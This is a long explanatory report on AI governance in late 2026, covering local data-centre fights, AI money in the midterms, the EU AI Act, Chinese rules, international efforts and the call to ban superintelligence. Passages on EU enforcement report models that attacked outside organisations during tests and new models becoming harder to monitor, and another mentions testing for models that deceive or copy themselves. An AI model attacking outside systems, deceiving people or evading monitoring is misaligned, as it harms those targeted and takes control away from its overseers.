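Residents usually object to electricity bills, noise, water use and the loss of farmland. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control. Some communities also object because they have lived with pollution for a long time. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the November votes to campaigns that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. The objection to pollution is stronger where developers use gas turbines on the site to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

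Construction unions often take the developers' side. Related expected the Saline project to create 2,500 union construction jobs. These jobs are temporary, but electricians and pipefitters move from one site to the next, so a long building boom can give them years of steady work. Developers add that a data centre brings in a lot of tax revenue without adding pupils to the local schools. They also argue that every community benefits from AI, and that the country cannot have AI if every community refuses to host data centres.

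Trump treats the dispute as one about national power. In September he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. China gains if American labs run short of compute, but people can worry about their power bills without being part of a conspiracy. Cheaper electricity for neighbours would probably do more to change their minds than accusing them of one. In March 2026 leading technology companies promised at the White House to pay for the power their data centres need. The promise is voluntary, so customers still depend on state regulators to enforce anything like it.

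### What a refusal can change

A community can protect itself from a project by refusing it, or win better terms by threatening to, but the developer can usually build somewhere else. The property firm CBRE found record construction in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the centre of the industry, as the busiest place to build. Only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets was vacant, which gives developers a strong reason to keep looking for sites. But CBRE also listed local approval among the main constraints on building, along with power and fibre-optic connections.

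A local board has almost no influence over how a company designs its AI. Its legal powers concern land, so it can demand quieter fans but can't make the company change the model's values. If it refused a data centre because it feared superintelligence, the developer would have a good argument that the board had exceeded its powers. In Saline, Related signed the settlement but does not train models, and OpenAI could train the same model at another site. The people who live nearby also have no special claim to decide what a model should do, since the model will affect everyone else too.

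Many refusals at once could slow AI development by making compute scarce. A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats urged in November, would do so more effectively. But a compute shortage is a crude way to slow development, because it would limit harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A lab could also keep training its next model by serving fewer customers, improving its training methods, or building abroad, as OpenAI already plans to do in Abu Dhabi.

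Refusals are easier to reverse than approvals. A town can repeal a ban, and a company can reapply with a better offer. Once a company has spent $43 billion on a data centre, a township is unlikely to make it leave.

### Public compute and public ownership

Several programmes would give the public its own computers. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) lets American researchers apply to use government and donated commercial machines for free. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, and it has supported hundreds of projects. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to run a longer-term version. The money is for coordination rather than a large supply of chips.

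California's SB 53 also contains a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A group of experts must report by 1 January 2027 on how to build it, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature provides money. New York has gone further, committing up to $275 million to Empire AI, a computing centre for its universities. That is less than 1 percent of the value of the Saline project. Public compute on this scale lets academics examine existing models and train smaller ones, but they still can't realistically compete with the frontier labs.

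Proposals for public ownership are more ambitious, but nobody has funded them. The advocacy group One Project wants the public to own a "governing share" of large AI companies through institutions independent of any administration. Its *How to Make AI Serve the Public* also calls for a public AI dividend, a share of the profits from AI across the economy that citizens would decide together how to spend. One Project thinks the public is most likely to get shares in AI companies during a crisis, in return for a bailout. As the Intel case shows, a government can already obtain shares in return for support, but it can also agree not to use its votes.

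Altman proposed a different version in 2021. Large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, and landowners would pay a similar tax. The fund would pay every adult a yearly dividend. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic recently was, would contribute $37.5 billion in shares a year, or about $140 for each American adult. The amount could grow quickly if AI companies came to dominate the economy.

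One Project cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as evidence that such schemes last. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a dividend since 1982, including $1,000 each in 2025. But the state already owned much of the oil, whereas a government would have to tax AI companies, buy their shares or bargain for them. One Project replies that AI companies built their models from writing, art and code that the public created. A dividend could also make regulation harder, because voters who received one would lose money whenever a safety rule reduced the companies' profits. Unlike a dividend alone, governing shares would give the public the power to accept that loss.

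## The 2026 US elections: AI money and voters

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the congressional elections of November 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). They funded both sides of a dispute over how strictly AI should be regulated and who should regulate it. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most Republicans whom either side had backed in close races lost.

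### Who paid, and what they wanted

Most of this money went through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions as long as they spend the money independently of the candidates they support. One person could give a candidate only $3,500 directly per election in 2026. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which held that independent spending is protected speech and does not corrupt politicians the way a direct gift might.

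Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found in Federal Election Commission filings that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders have given the network $125 million. It passes most of what it spends to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Brockman later joined Sam Altman in calling for shared limits on superintelligence, so his donations don't mean that he opposes all limits.

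Anthropic is the main funder of the rival network, Public First, which wants binding safety rules for frontier developers. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, according to Koltai. When the company announced a $20 million contribution in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while AI policy was made and warned that opponents of regulation had vast resources (WYSU, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC on the same side, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Public First Action does not have to name its donors, although Anthropic disclosed its own gift. A spokesman said Anthropic had restricted $20 million to educating the public, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Such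 a gift can still free other donations for campaigning.

The same article reports that both networks support some safeguards, including protections for children online. They disagree most clearly about preemption. Public First opposes freezing state laws unless Congress replaces them with adequate safeguards.

A third camp wants to make the AI industry's money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) calls its members "AI Populists". They include Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which gets money from Democratic donors.

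By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million for or against federal candidates, according to Gage, citing a tracker of FEC filings. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million. The $27.9 million figure may be too low. WYSU reported in June that Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, had already spent $23.5 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent about $10 million more on the general election. Even so, the supporters of regulation apparently spent more, largely because a leading AI company paid for much of their campaign.

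### Advertisements that do not mention AI

Few voters would have learned any of this from the advertisements. In Utah, Think Big told Democratic voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both advertisements, and neither mentioned AI. Public First's super PACs also praised candidates of both parties in Texas without mentioning AI. The Gober advertisement came closest to the subject, praising his support for technology investment to "defeat China", and cost about $372,000 to air, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

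A super PAC that wants to elect a friendly legislator has to campaign on the issues that decide people's votes, and AI is seldom the most important of them. Many voters also distrust AI, so an advertisement praising it could hurt the candidate. One conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, did promote AI in Kansas in support of Senator Roger Marshall, who lost. The group also warned that left-wing politicians would regulate AI for their own benefit.

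This silence weakens any claim that the winners have a mandate on AI. Voting for McAdams because he had stood up to Trump does not imply support for a federal law that would override California's.

### Alex Bores's campaign

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In 2026 he ran for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan, where the June Democratic primary would effectively decide the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

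An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) said that a single junior member would have little effect on federal AI law, but that groups such as Leading the Future spent so much on one seat to send a message to other candidates.

AI spending does not explain the result well. Bores lost despite having almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Attacks may work better than praise, and he might have caught up without them, but Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman he had once worked for. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that Leading the Future had not celebrated, which he took as a sign that the group knew they "were not responsible" for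 the defeat. But the group may have been quiet because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his win had not gained it an ally.

The money could frighten other candidates even if it did not decide this race. Legislators now know that sponsoring a strict AI bill might bring $8 million of attacks, and they cannot count on $15 million of help. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the AI groups' spending and won his June race for the Utah state Senate.

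### The record in November

Political groups like to publish the share of their candidates who won, which they can easily inflate by backing candidates who are certain to win. If a group gives $50,000 to each of 45 such candidates and $2 million to each of five candidates in close races, and only one of those five wins, it can advertise 46 winners out of 50, or 92 percent. But the four candidates who lost received $8 million of the $12.25 million it spent.

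The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods the AI groups copied, advertised nearly the same rate, with 86 winners in 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had backed losing candidates.

Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. The table lists only the closer races in which AI groups spent money, as reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Gage, Stan and White, 2026).

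| Race | AI groups' involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R), $3.2 million in filings or $4.8 million in press reports | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R), about $590,000 | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, $509,000; Guardrails Alliance against her, $612,000 | Buckhout lost |
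| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (R), $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, $263,000 | Ricketts won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R), about $1 million | Rogers lost |
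| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R), $810,000 | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R), $171,000 | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Roger Marshall (R), $81,000 | Marshall lost |

The Republican candidate lost ten of these eleven races, regardless of which AI group was involved. Of the nine candidates Gage lists as supported by Public First, all four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and four of the five Republicans lost. Guessing from party alone would have been right for eight of the nine.

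Other political money followed the same pattern. In general-election races with a declared winner, 44 percent of $3.2 billion in outside spending backed the winner, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). The main Senate Republican super PAC spent only 3 percent of its money on the winning side, while its Democratic counterpart spent all of its money there.

All ten of the AI Populists' targets lost, which gives them the best apparent record, but nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The national swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. The higher count of 11 targets includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups counted him.

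South Carolina offers the strongest evidence that AI money backfired, though the Democrat, Annie Andrews, might well have won without a backlash against it. She called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Republicans usually carry easily. But Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups spent very little, and in Texas.

### What voters wanted from AI policy

Some politicians and commentators have taken the result as a demand for regulation. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), the Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed AI safeguards and should not have to wait until 2028 for them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on exit polls in which a majority called data centres a top issue. In NBC's exit poll, which Gage cites, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centres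 a crucial or major factor in their vote.

But when the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's firm asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) also thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

These polls are compatible if they measured different things. A voter worried about a nearby data centre, but more about prices, could call data centres a major factor and still name prices as the issue that drove her vote. She would be counted in NBC's 56 percent but not in Buchanan's 1 percent.

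Party loyalty seems to have limited how much AI moved votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Overall, opponents of data centres favoured Democrats, but many would have done so anyway.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers a weaker argument. In an early count, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that the magazine rated as favourable to AI. To conclude that those records hurt them, one would need to know that the share was well below 87 percent among the Republicans who kept their seats.

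*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues more plausibly that AI added to worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the rich. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that voters felt the world was changing faster and that they had less and less control over it. He said they were not angry about one particular thing AI had done. Buchanan's respondents also wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, health insurers and drug makers.

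That gives Congress good reason to think AI regulation would be popular, but little guidance about what to pass, because the exit polls asked about data centres, either alone or together with AI. Congress can't tell from a voter's wish for lower electricity bills whether that voter wants the government to test frontier models before their release, or federal law to override the states'.

### What the new Congress can do

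Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027 and can then investigate AI policy without Trump's consent. The majority party chairs the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A committee could demand the evidence behind the June export order, the White House's unpublished testing framework, or OpenAI's records of the July breach at Hugging Face. Officials could refuse more easily than companies, because the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute someone who defies Congress.

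Democrats can also block preemption, because a federal law that overrides state AI laws has to pass both houses. States therefore keep their laws by default, and supporters of a single national rule will have to offer Democrats something in return for their votes.

Democrats need Republican support to pass a law of their own, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of extending debate to prevent a vote. On the morning after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to have as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives, which would leave them four votes short in the Senate. He thinks they could pass a bill in the first months of 2027 with tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He also sees a chance of stricter liability for developers or moratoria on data centres.

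Trump would still have to sign any such bill, or any law repealing his executive orders on AI. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. On Hashim's figures, that would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every member voted. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which are harder for a president to veto. Hashim speculates that Trump might sign a strong law because he hates losing and may replace the advisers who led him to defeat, but Trump spent September promising to stop anyone who tried to slow AI development.

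Democrats may also disagree with each other. Irwin and colleagues point out that very different kinds of Democrats won in November and that they have little consensus on AI. A senator from Kansas may prefer cheaper electricity to a licensing system for frontier models, and a Californian may refuse to give up SB 53 for either. The AI groups will also try to influence those choices. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028. Altman, whose company's president helped fund the group, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

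## What governments outside the United States can decide

Nearly all frontier models come from the United States, and their closest competitors come from China. Even Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, belongs to an American company. Other governments can regulate what AI companies sell in their territory, buy from a different supplier, pay for models of their own, or negotiate, but they can't directly decide what a lab in California or Hangzhou trains.

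### Countries without a frontier developer

Chatham House observes that most countries depend on American technology to some extent, while others prefer China's open-weight models. Relying on a service run from abroad is risky. The US order of June 2026, for example, cut foreign customers off from two of Anthropic's models. A government that downloads an open-weight model avoids that risk. But the developer has still chosen the model's values, and Chinese developers train their models to satisfy Chinese censorship rules.

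Most governments cannot afford to build a competitive model. In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Researchers can inspect how the universities trained it, but it is far less capable than a frontier model. The same year the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest more than 25 times as much in 2026 alone.

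Poorer countries have proposed sharing the cost. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants suggested regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Like the American programmes for academics, these pools would mainly help countries test and adapt existing models.

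Britain relies on negotiation with developers, who voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test frontier models before release and could withdraw that access.

A few countries control something the labs need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides where ASML may export them. Under American pressure, the government has kept the best machines out of China since 2019. The Netherlands can therefore affect how much compute exists without training any models itself, though it would find it much harder to use that power against the United States, an ally it relies on for defence.

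### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI sales. The elected European Parliament and the member governments passed the AI Act in 2024. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is placed in this category by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation, and a developer can argue that its own model should not be included.

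Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) estimate the compute used to train many language models as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, it would take 9.6 × 10^24, just under it. Training Apertus on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

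A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would reach 1.2 × 10^25 operations in about 28 days. The Act's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act does not reserve its main duties for companies with large revenues, as California's law does.

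If a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger one. A very capable small model could therefore stay below the threshold, which is one reason the Commission needs the power to add models itself.

Above the threshold, a developer has four main duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
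- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of open-weight models above the threshold must also meet these duties.

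The Act does not say in detail how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

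The duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

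A month before the Commission's new powers took effect, EU lawmakers had finished a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It mainly delayed rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and left the 10^25 threshold alone. The main dates, most of them from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), are:

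| Rule | Before the package | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

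The package also gave the AI Office sole authority over products, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model, and clearer powers to inspect companies on site.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. The incidents were the Hugging Face breach and Claude's attacks on three organisations, which Anthropic had disclosed. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, as described in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter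 #115*.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or fined anyone under these rules. It was preparing to investigate both companies, possibly that month, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both companies were testing their models at the time, and one of OpenAI's was an unreleased prototype. But the Act also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the Act did not apply before release. A company could reply that this requirement covers only models it later sells. If that reading prevails, the EU will have little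 control over how labs use their best models internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin.

The EU also depends on companies to report incidents. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can formally complain about its developer, but members of the public can use the office's complaint tool only for certain finished products.

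The Commission's power over American labs comes from the size of the European market. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could face a fine of $1.5 billion. It could avoid the Act by withdrawing from the EU and still train the same model at home, but it would lose a market of about 450 million people. A developer can also challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts. The United States can retaliate with tariffs, and a government facing them would have to decide whether to keep its rule. In August 2025 President Trump threatened substantial tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

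### Who decides in China

In China the Communist Party sets the goals for AI, and state agencies turn them into rules. Xi Jinping chairs the party's cyberspace commission, whose office is also the government's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A second party commission, created in 2023, directs science and technology policy. The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment, and the industry ministry oversees AI companies.

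China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

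A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that companies must test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Each company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything. Under the standard, companies should also watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, but there is no pass mark for this. The system is therefore much better at controlling the political content of a model's answers than at finding out whether its developer can control the model.

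Companies have more freedom before they release a product. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so under these rules they need no licence to train a model or use it internally. Companies can also influence the rules. The first draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final version only requires them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment think tank traces how Chinese academics and company researchers help shape such regulations.

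Much of the money for Chinese AI is private. The hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The state also has its own funds, including an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan that it set up in January 2025, and many local governments subsidise compute.

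The Chinese state can overrule a company's commercial judgment. In 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, to encourage them to use Chinese ones. Companies can lobby officials privately, but a court is very unlikely to overrule a decision that Communist Party leaders care about. The public can comment on many draft rules but has no vote on who makes them.

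China's official position is that the United Nations should lead the international governance of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for human control of AI and an equal right for every country to develop it, and opposes exclusive blocs. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The position suits China, which American export controls have cut off from the best chips, because an equal right to develop AI would include access to them. It also appeals to poorer countries. But neither the initiative nor China's 2025 action plan proposes a limit on how capable models may become or inspections of Chinese labs.

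### International attempts

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI, which is meant to give every country the same evidence. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the first dialogue in Geneva the next month by describing AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*. The panel's findings and the dialogue's conclusions are not binding.

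On 23 November, at the Barbados summit, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

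Guterres can only ask, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. According to Chatham House, the Trump administration prefers deals with individual partners to decisions that include everyone.

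President Emmanuel Macron of France sought agreement among a smaller group. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They promise shutdown mechanisms, warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate".

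The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. It has no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties. Companies that sell in the EU must by law test their models and report incidents whether or not they sign, so the call adds most in countries without such a law.

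The EU hopes that Trump's defeat in the midterm elections will help it win support for a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot force them to follow its recommendations.

The United States and China have barely begun to discuss limits on AI development, and their talks have produced no binding ones. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement without any inspections. Early in July 2026, Chatham House saw promising signs of further talks, but thought the race between the two countries made it hard for them to agree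 on safety. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, in talks that July. American officials see distillation as a way of copying American models.

### Who should set international limits

Guterres argues that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). If an American or Chinese lab lost control of a model, the model could attack a hospital in Barbados as easily as one in Boston. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so even a perfectly democratic American decision would leave out nearly everyone at risk. There is also a practical reason to include other countries, since the governments best able to impose limits gain most from having the leading labs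 and may set those limits too loosely.

The opposing argument is that a limit protects nobody unless the countries with frontier labs obey it, and only a few governments could check whether they do. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the world's frontier labs, while one among the other 191 UN members would cover almost none. Large meetings also take time, and the panel itself warned that AI is outpacing governments' ability to adapt.

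The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning them, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has achieved much more, because inspectors check that countries without the weapons are not building them. But it let five countries keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all five still have them. An AI agreement written only by the leading powers could likewise subject latecomers to strict inspections while requiring only vague promises from the leaders.

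The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, combined broad participation with enforcement. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the harmful chemicals. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich members later paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every UN member has now joined. An AI treaty could similarly take effect only after countries with most of the world's frontier compute had joined, deny advanced chips to those that refused, and give poorer members compute and a vote on later limits. ASML's chipmaking machines and Taiwan's chip factories would give countries other than the United States and China some power to enforce it.

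AI would be harder to control than those chemicals, because substitutes became available fairly quickly and no country expected to dominate the others by making more of the chemicals. The United States and China would still have to accept the treaty first. Other countries can encourage them to sign by offering access to their markets and chip equipment, but cannot force either to do so.

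## The call to ban superintelligence until the public agrees

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. At least 71,390 people have signed it. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Most government and company plans put forward in 2026 concerned how to build advanced AI, but the signatories wanted the public to decide first whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

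### The statement and its signatories

The one-sentence demand calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. It also requires "strong public buy-in", a phrase the organisers did not define. The ban would not affect existing products. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents ordinary AI tools as a way to solve serious problems, and objects that companies are pursuing something far more dangerous without "broad public consent".

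The signatories include the world's two most cited scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among them and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total number of signatures is weak evidence of public opinion, because anyone could sign and there was no way for opponents to record their disagreement.

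The institute had made a milder request in March 2023, when it asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None did. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which did not commit them to any action. None of the three signed the 2025 statement.

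No government had adopted the ban by early December 2026. The closest proposal in Congress is a bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders to prohibit recursive self-improvement. The lab employees who published their own statement in July 2026 asked only for the means to slow down. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman came closer to the first condition that November, when they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but they wanted the labs to agree on the limits. President Trump's renaming of AI has also made the demand harder to explain, because what the US government now calls Super Intelligence includes spam filters.

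### What would count as buy-in

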